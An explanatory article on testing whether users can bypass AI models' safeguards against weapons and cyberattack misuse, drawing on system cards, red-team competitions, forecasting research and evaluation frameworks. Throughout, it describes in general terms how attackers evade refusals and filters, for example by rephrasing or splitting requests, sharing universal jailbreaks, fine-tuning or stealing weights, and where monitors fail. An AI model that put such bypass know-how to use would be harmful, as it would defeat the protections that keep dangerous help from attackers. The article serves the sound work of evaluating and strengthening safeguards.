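# Testing whether users can bypass an AI model's safeguards against dangerous use

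## The safeguards and the question the tests answer

Safeguard testing means attacking an AI model's protections to learn whether people can get dangerous help from the model despite them. Developers, government institutes and hired specialists all do it. They focus mostly on biological weapons, chemical weapons and attacks on computer systems. A safeguard is any measure a developer uses to stop users from getting such help, and a bypass, commonly called a jailbreak, is a way of getting it anyway.

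On 17 July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a product that browses the web, runs code and carries out long tasks for its user. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that seven outside experts in biosafety and biosecurity each spent three to five hours with a version that did not refuse requests. On average, they rated its knowledge and troubleshooting at about the level of a subject-matter expert, but they also found errors that could set a semi-experienced person back by months. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but decided to proceed as though it could. It therefore released the product with refusals, filters and a system for banning users, and an internal advisory group judged these safeguards sufficient. Testing whether users can bypass the safeguards provides evidence for or against such a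 judgment.

### What happens to a harmful request

The first safeguard against a user who asks ChatGPT agent for help making a biological weapon is the model itself. OpenAI trained it to refuse every request for weaponization help, and never to give detailed, actionable assistance on dual-use topics, which have uses in both medicine and weapons. A safeguard trained into the model is called a post-training mitigation. OpenAI also wrote a taxonomy to define what help is acceptable, ranging from help with no likely legitimate use to general scientific explanation. Most of the difficult decisions fall in a class between these two, which covers vaccine research but could also cover the development of a threat.

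A model trained to refuse dangerous requests still answers some of them. OpenAI tested this training with prompts from a red team (people engaged to find bypasses and report them) whose members all held PhDs relevant to biosafety. The model responded safely to 87.9 percent of these prompts, so without other safeguards, roughly one in eight would have produced an unsafe response. The figure for o4-mini, an older model that OpenAI did not class as highly capable in biology, was 77.9 percent. On a filtered sample resembling risky real traffic, the newer model responded safely to 96.9 percent of prompts.

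Inference-time mitigations add further protection while the model is in use. The main kind is the classifier, a model trained to sort text into categories such as harmful and harmless. An input classifier checks what the user sends. An output classifier checks the model's answer before the user gets it, and can catch a harmful answer even when the question was disguised well enough to look innocent.

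Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains how the company built both kinds for its model Claude Opus 4. Anthropic first wrote a document, which it calls a constitution, listing prohibited uses, clearly permissible uses, and uses that might be permissible but touch on the threats it worries about. It then used the constitution to generate artificial prompts and answers for each group, and trained the classifiers on them. At launch, the classifiers covered only biological weapons.

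OpenAI filters content in two stages. A fast classifier first checks only whether a piece of text concerns biology. If it does, a slower reasoning model assigns the text to a class in the taxonomy, which determines whether the user may see it. The two filters cover all of the product's traffic, including user messages, calls to outside tools and final answers. In OpenAI's tests, the fast classifier caught 96.0 percent of biology-related content. The reasoning model caught 83.8 percent of the dangerous content in a deliberately hard set, which included jailbreaks that had beaten an earlier version of the model. About a third of what it flagged in that set should have been let through, but OpenAI accepted these errors in order to catch more dangerous content.

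I would be wary of multiplying these figures, even for a rough estimate, because of how attackers work. If 12.1 percent of hard prompts get past the model, and the two filters together miss about 20 percent of what reaches them, multiplying implies that about 2.4 percent would get past both the model and the filters.

The whole system's resistance to attack can be measured only by attacking the model and its filters together. Separate tests of each layer use different test sets and, more importantly, the layers do not fail independently. An attacker who has found a prompt that gets past the model reworks it until it gets past the filters too.

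The remaining layers work after an answer has reached the user. The developer logs conversations, within limits set by privacy and retention rules, and runs further monitors on the logs. Anthropic notes that these offline monitors can be more accurate than the live filters because no user is waiting for a reply, though they cannot intervene immediately. Account-level monitoring covers many requests from one user or group, which may reveal a pattern that no single message shows. At OpenAI, automated systems and human reviewers, including biothreat experts, check suspicious conversations and ban the users responsible. OpenAI also tries to stop banned users from returning under another account, and in extreme cases may notify the police.

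Developers also use two measures outside this sequence. The first is know-your-customer checks, which verify who a user is so that a developer can loosen the filters for some people. Anthropic exempts vetted organizations from certain classifier blocks, and OpenAI planned a similar programme for biodefense and the life sciences. The second is repairing safeguards that fail. When Anthropic learns of a jailbreak, it can generate many variants of the attack and train a classifier on them, aiming to close the gap within days to weeks. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sorts all these measures by function. System safeguards stop a person with access from getting harmful behaviour from the model, access safeguards deny that person access, and maintenance safeguards keep the other two working as attacks improve.

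OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, again lists refusals, live monitors and offline detection. OpenAI has now also linked these layers by training the model so that its refusals can become stricter for users flagged as potentially high risk, as the company's *Safety overview* (2026) explains.

### Why the argument now rests on the safeguards

For years, developers could defend a release more easily, by showing in tests that the model could not help with a weapon. A jailbreak would then give an attacker nothing useful, so the quality of the model's refusals hardly mattered. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) calls this an inability argument. For a model with dangerous capabilities, the paper's alternative is a "red teamed" argument, in which people attack the safeguards and the developer reasons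 from how hard the attack was.

Anthropic was the first of the two companies to make the switch. On 22 May 2025 (Crouse, 2025, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*), it announced that Claude Opus 4 would run under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of protections in its own policy. The policy requires them once a model can significantly assist people with basic scientific training in obtaining, producing or deploying chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but it could no longer rule it out, because the model clearly outscored its predecessor on proxy tasks and some outside testers reported that its behaviour was qualitatively different from anything they had tried before. Anthropic also wanted to practise with the protections before it needed them, and kept the option of removing them if further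 tests had favourable results.

Eight weeks later, OpenAI classed ChatGPT agent as "High" for biological risk. Fortune (2025) reported that it was the company's first product to receive that classification. OpenAI reasoned that its previous models were already close to the threshold, and that a series of minor steps could take a model across it without any single step looking decisive. OpenAI also treated gpt-5-thinking the same way.

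Both decisions were precautionary and don't prove that either model could have helped a novice build a weapon. But a developer can no longer argue that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous capability once the developer cannot rule that capability out, which happens well before anyone can demonstrate it. By September 2026, OpenAI had gone further on computer attacks and judged that GPT-6 Astra did meet its "Critical" threshold, not just that it might. A model at that level, given suitable tools and access, can break into many strongly defended systems through flaws that nobody had discovered before, and needs little human direction to do it. OpenAI still released it broadly, and the case for releasing a model with that capability has to rest on its safeguards.

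OpenAI made two claims about ChatGPT agent's safeguards that evidence could contradict. The first is that users cannot cause severe harm by the routes in its threat model. The second is that if dangerous help does get through, OpenAI will detect the misuse and respond before it leads to severe harm. The claims rely on the assumption that a would-be attacker needs to keep probing the model for weeks or months. Anthropic assumes something similar, so both companies concentrate on the universal jailbreak, a reusable method that unlocks most harmful requests in a domain. Anthropic says explicitly that its measures do not aim to stop narrower jailbreaks or the extraction of single facts that are easy to find elsewhere. A tester who extracts one bad answer has therefore not shown that the safeguards are inadequate by this standard.

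OpenAI conceded that someone might discover a new universal jailbreak after launch. It judged the risk small enough because such jailbreaks are hard to find, people who look for them may lose their accounts, and it expected to hear of any that became public and patch them. The last reason doesn't apply to an attacker who keeps a jailbreak private, so stopping that attacker depends entirely on monitoring and on how hard jailbreaks are to find.

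The tests rest on the inference that if a developer tries to misuse its own system and fails, an outsider will fail too. Shah and colleagues describe this inference but call it naive, because a bad actor may put in much more effort than the developer did. To compensate, they propose giving the red team unfair advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or filters set to a looser threshold. They acknowledge that red teaming can quantify how difficult access is, but that more research is needed to relate that figure to overall risk.

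### Capability with safeguards off and on

Testing the safeguards alone doesn't show how bad a failure would be. To measure that, developers make a helpful-only model, a version that does not refuse, and test what it can do. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues argued in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (March 2025) that companies should publish measurements of both this model and the safeguarded one. They call the two versions pre-mitigation and post-mitigation. The "pre" can mislead, because a developer may train refusal alongside everything else, so that no earlier version without safeguards exists and someone has to build one separately.

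| Measurement | What a reader learns | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Capability with safeguards off | Roughly how much help an attacker gets after a complete bypass, or from a stolen copy | How hard a bypass is, and whether the refusals and filters work |
| Dangerous help obtained with safeguards on | How well the safeguards held against the attacks that testers tried | What untried attacks would achieve, and how much harm a success would do |

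Both measurements are lower bounds, since better prompting might draw out more ability and a better attack might draw out more help. Together, they still distinguish cases that either alone would not. A weak model that refuses unreliably may be safe to release, but its poor refusals suggest that more capable successors could be dangerous. A dangerous model that refuses reliably may be fit for release through the developer's own service but not as a download.

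Bowen and colleagues tried this on four models of the time. Without access to helpful-only versions, they estimated capability from about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions, worded mildly enough that the models almost never refused. They then had a model rewrite the questions as open requests, kept the 39 that a safety filter classed as unsafe, and counted how often each model complied. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both scored 70 to 75 percent on the chemistry questions, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests and o1 with only 10 to 15 percent. If 60 percent accuracy is already too dangerous, GPT-4o needed stronger safeguards before any deployment, while o1 might be deployed under suitable restrictions. If the limit is 80 percent, both might be deployed. Thirty-nine questions are too few to settle anything about those models, and the researchers do not claim otherwise,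 but the example shows how much the decision to deploy a model depends on where someone sets the limit.

One objection to double reporting is that a developer needs only one good argument, so testing can stop once it shows that the model is incapable or that it reliably refuses. Bowen and colleagues answer that the second measurement helps with planning for later models and for the worst case. Now that inability arguments have begun to fail, a simpler answer is that nobody can say how strong safeguards should be without knowing what the model could do if they failed. A stronger objection is that a helpful-only model is itself worth stealing. Bowen and colleagues respond with strict access rules, and OpenAI's safeguards for ChatGPT agent included security controls against the theft of a helpful-only version.

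The GPT-6 Astra results show how much refusals can distort a capability score. On a test of troubleshooting laboratory protocols, OpenAI reports 48.44 percent for the model as it answered and 63.46 percent after adjusting for refusals. But a helpful-only version does not always score higher. On one protein-prediction task it scored 0.35 and the ordinary model scored 0.40, so removing refusals may have reduced its ability, or the gap may be noise. A test can also leave only some safeguards on. OpenAI ran its published jailbreak tests of Astra with the model's trained refusals in place and the production filters off, so those scores cover only one layer of the system.

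### Routes that avoid the filters

Some attackers can avoid the classifiers. Many developers let customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own data. Bowen and colleagues cite several studies in which attackers got past the moderation on such services and restored unsafe behaviour. Attackers can also steal a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, and run it without the developer's filters, logs or bans. Anthropic describes more than 100 security controls against this, including a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the files are very large, a low enough limit gives the company time to notice a theft.

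Nobody needs to steal an open-weight model, because the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. Users can then fine-tune the model to stop refusing, and the developer can't cut off their access. The score with safeguards off is therefore a nearly complete measure of such a model's danger, and Bowen and colleagues conclude that open release is clearly unsafe if that score is dangerous. The AI Security Institute leaves protection against model theft out of its principles for safeguard evaluation. The tests in the following sections likewise concern models that a developer serves from its own systems, where it can still filter answers, read logs and close accounts.

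## Why users can get more out of a model than its testers did

A developer tests a model for a few weeks, and then the public, often millions of people, uses it for months. Elicitation means drawing out a model's capabilities, and the elicitation gap is the difference between what the testers got out of a model and what its users will get.

Users may find better ways to use the model than the testers did, for example by giving it tools, writing scaffolding (software that runs the model in a loop and feeds it the results of its own actions), or adding their own skills. A complete bypass would then be more harmful than the test with safeguards off suggested, even if the refusals and filters work exactly as measured. Users may also find bypasses that the testers missed, in which case the safeguards are weaker than they looked, even if the testers judged the model's abilities correctly.

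A model's test score can change completely just because testers use the model better. In 2024, Google's Project Naptime applied basic elicitation techniques to cybersecurity tests published by Meta, and the score on one class of tests rose from 5 percent to 100 percent. Based on the original scores alone, the models would have seemed nearly incapable of those tasks.

### What users have that testers lack

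Users make far more attempts than testers do. According to The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test*, nearly 2,000 people made 1.8 million attacks on 22 models between 8 March and 6 April 2025, in a competition that Gray Swan AI organized and the AI Security Institute hosted. More than 62,000 attacks succeeded, or about one in 29, and every model failed at least once in every category of forbidden behaviour. The average participant made about 900 attempts. A hired team of 20 working at the same pace would have made 18,000 in the month, which is 1 percent of the total. The same difference in scale applies to attacks on filters against weapons help, but the success rates don't, because the forbidden behaviours in the competition included leaking private data and making illegal transactions.

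A large number of users can get more out of a model than a few testers partly because they make more attempts. A model's output is partly random, so it may refuse a request several times and then answer it. When attacks taken from the competition were tried once, they got the model to break the rules 20 to 60 percent of the time, depending on the model. Nearly every attack worked within ten tries.

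Users also have more time than testers. The seven experts who assessed ChatGPT agent for OpenAI spent a combined total of at most 35 hours with it. An attacker can work that long in a week and keep trying for as long as the model is available, returning to a failed approach after reading more or talking to someone else.

The people who use a model are also more varied than any team a developer can hire. A biology red team tends to consist of biologists who work from the developer's list of forbidden requests. The public includes people with other jobs, languages and ways of phrasing things, and some of them will find a bypass by accident while trying to do something harmless. Testers also usually look for a universal jailbreak, while an attacker may need help with only one step of a plan and can use another company's model for the rest.

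Once one user has found a bypass, others can reuse it without any skill. In the Gray Swan competition, attacks that beat the most secure models often worked on other companies' models too. One attack succeeded 58 percent of the time on one of Google's models, 50 percent on a second and 45 percent on a third. Sharing a method also makes the developer more likely to learn of it and patch it, unless it circulates only in a small group.

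Finally, users can try techniques that didn't exist when the model was tested. Researchers keep publishing attacks, programmers keep improving scaffolding, and developers release newer models that can write attacks themselves.

### What testers have that users lack

Testers start with several advantages over users. They often know more about the dangerous subject than an attacker would, so they can tell a useful answer from a plausible wrong one. Many also have grey-box access, meaning some inside information or privileges that ordinary users lack. A tester who can see which layer of safeguards blocked a request can work on that layer alone, while a user sees only that the request failed. Testers can also send thousands of flagged requests without losing their accounts. The developer may help them by explaining how the filters work, switching some filters off or supplying a helpful-only model.

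The testers' advantages matter most when finding a bypass takes long, conspicuous probing or knowledge of how the filters work. A user who tried to find the same bypass would keep losing accounts. The number of users matters more when a bypass depends on an odd idea that few people would have, because a thousand more people are then more likely to find it than one more expert. Testers can't try techniques that appear later unless the developer keeps testing after release.

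A red team's failure to find a bypass is therefore fairly good evidence about what a lone attacker with ordinary access and accounts to lose will find, but weak evidence about what the whole public will find in a year.

### The arithmetic of rare successes

Suppose each attempt has the same probability p of getting dangerous help, and attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1−p, so all n attempts fail with probability (1−p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore 1−(1−p)^n. The table gives the results when p is 0.01 percent, or one success in 10,000 attempts.

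| Attempts | Chance of at least one success | Expected number of successes |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 3 percent | 0.03 |
| 3,000 | 26 percent | 0.3 |
| 30,000 | 95 percent | 3 |
| 1,000,000 | practically certain | 100 |

A red team that makes 3,000 attempts to bypass this model's safeguards will probably fail every time. Its report will be accurate, but users will still succeed about 100 times in their first million attempts.

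The same calculation can also show which success rates a test result leaves possible. If testers make 3,000 attempts without a success, the highest success rate p compatible with that result at 95 percent confidence solves the equation (1−p)^3,000 = 0.05. The answer is about 0.1 percent, which statisticians approximate by dividing 3 by the number of attempts. At that rate, a million attempts would produce about 1,000 successes. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but 3,000 failures can't establish that. To lower the bound to one expected success in a million attempts, the testers would have to fail about three million times in a row, which is more attempts than the users would make.

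Real attempts are not independent, however, so a test with no successes is weaker evidence than it looks. Three thousand attempts by one team may come down to 50 ideas with 60 variations on each. If the variations on an idea mostly succeed or fail together, the team has effectively run closer to 50 trials than 3,000, and the same shortcut gives an upper bound of 6 percent on the share of ideas that work.

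Users repeat themselves and copy one another, so a million attempts may contain only a few thousand different ideas. The chance that at least one works is therefore lower than the formula gives for a million independent attempts. Bans lower that chance further by cutting off people who keep trying.

Learning and sharing have the opposite effect. An attacker who studies each refusal improves, so p rises during the campaign. When someone finds a reliable method and shares it, p jumps for everyone who has it, perhaps from one in 10,000 to better than one in two, until the developer fixes the flaw. The formula therefore probably predicts the first success too early, at least when attackers learn little from their failures, and badly underestimates how many more can follow.

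### Forecasting failures that no test has seen

Attempts also differ in quality, and a few unusually effective ones account for much of the risk. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025, mostly at Anthropic) used this variation in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to predict failures at a larger scale than the test. An ordinary test records only whether a query produced a harmful answer, whereas they measured each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a randomly sampled answer to it is harmful. If a model refuses a query 999 times in 1,000, an ordinary test will almost always record a refusal, but the elicitation probability of 0.1 percent shows that the model sometimes gives a harmful answer.

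The method then estimates how much more effective the best query becomes as the number of queries grows. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches, so that Q(1,000) is roughly the best an attacker would find among 1,000 queries. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score decreases linearly with that score. By definition, a share of 1/n lies above the score for Q(n), so that score satisfies −log n = aψ + b, where a is negative. The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to larger n.

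Each time the number of queries grows tenfold, −log Q(n) shrinks to a constant fraction of its previous value. That fraction is 0.7 in the invented figures below.

| Number of queries | −log Q(n) | Q(n) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.005 percent | Test |
| 1,000 | 7 | 0.09 percent | Test |
| 10,000 | 4.9 | 0.7 percent | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 3.43 | 3 percent | Forecast |

A developer with these results would have seen no query work as often as once in 1,000 tries, but would still forecast that, among 100,000 queries, one would work in about three of every 100 tries.

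The forecast can also give the chance that at least one of many different queries gets a harmful answer. This uses the earlier formula with a separate probability for each query, so the chance is 1 − (1−p₁)(1−p₂)…, where each factor in the product is the chance that one query fails. Jones and colleagues found that this chance can be high even when no single query works reliably, because many small probabilities can combine into a large one.

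To check the method, the researchers chose 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and had a helpful-only version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 100,000 queries about each. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of these queries and compared them with results from samples of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast for the most effective query came within a factor of ten of the true probability 72 percent of the time, and 86 percent of the time when they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the queries instead of just the top ten. Those are large errors, though many of the probabilities were so small that the absolute differences averaged less than 0.02. The method's forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous direction, 34 percent of the time, compared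 with 72 percent for the simpler method.

Most of these tests measured the chance that the model would produce one specific harmful sentence, because calculating this takes little computation. The same information in other words would be just as useful to an attacker. In a smaller and more realistic test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled whole answers and looked for a keyword that signalled useful instructions. In 75 percent of cases, they correctly predicted whether at least one query would work more than half the time.

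The researchers also used the forecasts to predict whether an attacker with a fixed budget would do better to buy queries from a stronger model or at least ten times as many from a weaker one. In one example, the stronger model did better with the same number of queries, but buying ten times as many from the weaker model was the better choice. Across 223 such choices, the forecasts were right 63 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for always giving the more common answer. Where the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79 percent of the time.

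Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated attackers don't adapt to refusals, that the test queries and the later ones come from the same source, and that the forecasts reach at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test. They expect the fitted line to extend to billions of queries, but checking this would cost too much. The larger problem is that the method deals with only one cause of the elicitation gap, the number of attempts. Variety, shared methods and new techniques all change which queries people send, and a line fitted to the old queries doesn't account for those changes.

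### Giving testers an advantage

The usual remedy for testers being outnumbered by the public is to make their task easier than a user's. They need this advantage because one successful prompt proves that a model can complete a dangerous task, but failed prompts don't prove that it can't. The testers may not have found the right prompt, and nobody can search all the reasonable prompts, tools and training methods. A claim that a model is incapable therefore depends on the often unstated assumption that the testers tried at least as hard as anyone will after release. That assumption is almost never true when testers have the same access as the public and only a few weeks to work.

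Testers with better access to a model can make a stronger case that users won't get much more out of it than the tests showed. With a helpful-only model, they don't have to get past refusals. Fine-tuning it on tasks similar to those in the test brings them closer to its full ability. They can also give it many attempts at each task and count the best one, if an attacker could do the same. The developer can add a safety buffer by acting on a score somewhat below the level it considers dangerous, so that moderate improvements by users don't take the model past that level.

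METR (formerly ARC Evals), a research organization that measures what AI models can do on their own, turned this into a procedure in its 2024 guidelines. Testers first give the model basic fine-tuning and good tools. They then run it on practice tasks, read the transcripts, and improve the setup until they have dealt with the main causes of failure. They run the real test only after that. How they handle each remaining failure depends on its type.

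| Kind of failure | Example | Treatment in the real test |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious: easy to fix and unrelated to ability | The model refuses on ethical grounds, or a software bug cuts off its instructions | Fix the problem and run the task again, patch it and continue, or count the run as a success |
| Real: no obvious fix | The model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept | Let the failure stand, after an honest attempt to fix such failures on the practice tasks |
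| Tradeoff: a fix for one kind of task may cause trouble on another | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of budget | Treat it as spurious, or fix it on the practice tasks and let any later failure stand |

A refusal counts as spurious because a small amount of fine-tuning is likely to remove it. Counting a refused run as a success can overstate what the model can do, since the model might have failed even if it hadn't refused. But when deciding whether to release a model, it is safer to overestimate its abilities than to underestimate them.

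The guidelines also let testers stop looking for improvements once they have dealt with every spurious failure on the practice tasks and every other major type of failure. If new types keep appearing, they may stop after dealing with the five most important causes of failure. An outside reviewer can read the transcripts and check that each failure in the final score belongs there. When testers finish, they declare that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically and that their safety margin is sufficient. METR suggests checking this declaration later by asking another team to beat the score.

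That check would be valuable because the procedure lacks evidence. When METR published it, METR had not yet run a full evaluation this way or confirmed that failures fall into these three groups, and it called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". The size of the safety buffer is also a guess. A buffer can account for small improvements by users, but not for testers who barely tried. In the Naptime case, the original score was off by 95 points, so a 20-point buffer would have been far too small.

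OpenAI applied two of these ideas to GPT-6 Astra. In August 2026, before finishing its tests, it said that preliminary results were strong enough that it could not rule out the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. The following month, it published cyber results for Astra and noted that they reflected a special access tier, "not the default production configuration".

A helpful-only model mainly helps with one side of the elicitation gap, since it can't reveal bypasses that a red team missed. To allow for missed bypasses, red teams need the advantages that Shah and colleagues propose, such as filters set to a looser threshold.

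### A result that is only a floor

In September 2026, the security company Irregular published *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, based on its own tests of the model. The model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but Irregular did not observe it successfully attacking fully hardened ones.

In December, the AI Security Institute reported on a harder test of its own, Zero Energy, which it had spent five months building. The test simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* explains that the institute planted no route into the protected systems, so a model had to find one. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, citing another outlet, says that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design and found no complete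 path to the target. The institute expected no public model to finish the test in 2026.

Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra finished the simulation in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra, the model that Irregular had tested, finished it in all 11 completed runs. An infrastructure fault cut short one more. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. The median successful run cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

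The AI Security Institute treats these results as a minimum. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* quotes the institute as saying that the models' capabilities "likely exceed what we have shared". Better scaffolding, a larger budget or a human steering the model could all improve the results, and the institute did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. The elicitation gap therefore appears here too, even though the institute had switched the safeguards off.

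The models can do at least this well on this simulated network, but real networks are harder to attack in several ways. Nobody monitored Zero Energy for intruders or responded to them. Some of its protections were off, and its software lacked the latest security updates. A configuration mistake gave the models more initial access than the institute intended, though it gave them no passwords. In the passage Mathur quotes, the institute adds that a real attacker would have to get into the network first, deal with the model's safeguards and monitoring, and avoid or outpace any security team.

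Irregular's finding and the institute's can both be correct because they concern different targets. A failed attack shows only the limit of one setup against one target, so anyone who took the September result as a limit on GPT-6 Astra would have been poorly prepared for what happened in December. Even the institute, which knew its own network better than anyone, misjudged how long it would withstand an attack.

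### What ordinary users get out of a model

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that red-team exercises end as soon as harmful content appears, so these tests don't show whether a person could use the content or could have found it with a search engine. The paper recommends comparing people working alone with ordinary tools, the model working alone, and people working with the model. The uplift ratio is the score of people with the model divided by the score of people alone. Dividing the score of people with the model by the better of the other two scores shows whether they outperform both people alone and the model alone.

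*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a large study of novices, comes close to this design. The researchers recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten had non-scientific backgrounds in subjects such as English or film, and worked through many written questions, alternating between the internet alone and the internet plus AI models. The researchers randomly assigned each of the other 47, who had technical backgrounds, to one condition, usually for a single programming or design task. Those with AI could use several leading models of mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The study covered eight sets of tasks and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest.

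The headline result, that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), is a ratio of the odds of answering correctly. Accuracy itself was about 5 percent without AI and a little over 17 percent with it, somewhat more than three times as high. Novices with AI still got most questions wrong, but the questions were hard. On a virology troubleshooting test, they scored 27.7 percent, compared with 5.1 percent for novices without AI and 22.2 percent for experts with internet access but no AI. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four question sets with expert scores.

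The exception among the eight sets was a long virology design task, on which people with AI scored 53.4 percent and people without it scored 58.2 percent, a difference too small to be meaningful. Zhang and colleagues gave everyone the key scientific paper, which they think removed much of the advantage of having a model. They also accidentally left part of the question out of the instructions.

The models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them. On a molecular biology test, the best model alone scored 49.2 percent, while novices with access to several models scored 25.3 percent. On LAB-Bench, a set of practical biology questions, the figures were 60.5 and 42.2 percent. The novices beat the best model on a broader set of very difficult questions, scoring 27.8 percent against its 21.1 percent. On most of these tasks, however, the typical user got less out of the models than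 a simple automated test did, which is the opposite of the elicitation gap that worries developers.

That is less reassuring than it sounds, because a developer has to plan for the most capable attackers among millions of users, and an average over 57 people reveals little about them. Novices can also improve. On most of the task sets, people with AI improved their scores as they kept working, while the scores of those without it barely changed.

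Zhang and colleagues write in their abstract that 89.6 percent of participants with AI reported little difficulty in getting dual-use information despite the safeguards. The evidence is weaker than this suggests. Participants wrote a free-form reflection after each task, and an AI model sorted the reflections by content. The 89.6 percent are the participants who gave no sign of difficulty with safeguards. The suggested questions asked about unhelpful or frustrating moments but didn't mention safeguards or refusals, so someone who met a refusal and didn't think it worth writing down would count as having had no difficulty.

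Much of the work consisted of exam questions about laboratory methods, which a developer may well want its model to answer, so an answer doesn't show that a safeguard failed. Models did refuse on more sensitive subjects. When the researchers tested four models without participants on the long virology design task, two refused most or all of the prompts. The study also provides little evidence about newer filters. Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released with its new biology classifiers, came out halfway through, and only 11 percent of participants used it. The study supports a narrower conclusion, that ordinary people got a great deal of advanced biology help from the models of 2025 and few complained that safeguards had stopped them.

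All of these tasks took place on a computer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomized trial in which novices did biology tasks in a physical laboratory over several weeks, some with access to AI models and some without. Access reduced the time and number of attempts people needed to grow cells, but participants who used the models more did not perform better. The group with access became less confident in the models' usefulness between the second and eighth weeks, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The researchers suggest that people may learn skills such as keeping a sample sterile, or judging by eye whether cells are healthy, more easily from a demonstration than from text. For such work, more time with a model may add little to what a user can do, even without safeguards.

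## How a test of safeguards is designed and scored

The AI Security Institute (AISI) divides the evaluation of safeguards into five steps. A developer states what its safeguards must achieve, describes them, gathers evidence of how well they work, plans how to keep checking them after release, and decides whether the evidence and the plan are good enough. AISI's paper, *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, comes with a template of questions for developers to answer.

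The steps apply to any kind of misuse. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) works through them in detail for a hypothetical developer, including how the developer should pay its red team. The paper presents its design as one option among several, but any tester has to make the same choices, and almost every choice can make safeguards look stronger or weaker than they are.

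### Stating the requirement and describing the safeguards

Developers often start from a rule for users, such as a ban on using the model for cyberattacks. The institute recommends turning this rule into a requirement that the safeguards prevent such use, and specifying which attackers the requirement covers and what the developer assumes about them. Without those details, a single success among millions of users would violate the requirement, and no test could rule that out in advance.

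In Clymer and colleagues' example, the attacker is a novice with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. The safeguards must keep the expected harm from such people below a chosen threshold. A test built on this requirement shows little about what a trained virologist or a state-funded group could do.

The developer also has to decide what it is testing. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026), a project on biological evaluations, distinguishes tests of a bare model, a configured system, a set of safeguards, and people working with AI, because each kind of test supports different conclusions.

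The second step is to list the safeguards in the deployed system. One model may have several lists, since a developer may offer it with different safeguards on different platforms or to different customers. For this reason, *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the AI policy research organization GovAI, asks developers to report on each major deployment configuration. A good result for the consumer app doesn't show that the safeguards work for a business customer whose filters the developer has loosened.

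The layers also need testing separately and together. *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (Wang, Knight and colleagues, 2025) points out that a strong safeguard can hide a weak one. If a filter and the model's refusals block exactly the same requests, the second layer adds nothing, and a test of the whole system won't reveal this.

### Choosing the harmful requests

The developer first needs a set of harmful requests that the red team will try to get the model to answer. In Clymer and colleagues' design, experts on the threat write requests for each stage of a path to harm, in roughly the proportions a real attacker would need. The people who build the safeguards don't see the set, so they can't tune the safeguards to it.

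Attackers can often get dangerous information by asking for something that looks harmless, so a test that used only the experts' bluntly worded requests would overstate the safeguards' strength. Clymer and colleagues therefore let red-teamers rephrase a request or break it into parts, and score only the information they obtain.

Some requests are too dangerous to show to a red team, so the developer may substitute safer ones on a related subject. It then has to show that its safeguards block the substitutes about as thoroughly as the dangerous requests. If it trained its filters mainly on the dangerous subject, the red team will get answers to the substitutes more easily, and the safeguards will look worse than they are. Training mainly on the related subject would make them look better than they are.

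There may also be too many routes to harm for any set of tasks to cover. For malware, Clymer and colleagues suggest choosing tasks that are especially easy or close to legitimate programming, because if attackers can't get help with those, they probably can't get help with the rest. That inference needs its own evidence, and the method as a whole works poorly for any harm that takes only a few requests.

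Even with a representative set of requests, the total score can be misleading. Red-teamers in this design may work on the requests in any order, so they will look for the easy ones. Someone who gets 12 answers about one stage of the path and none about another scores 12, although a real attacker might be stuck at the second stage. A variant scores each person by the stage with the fewest answers, which here is zero. Which score is better depends on whether an attacker could get the missing information from a textbook or another company's model.

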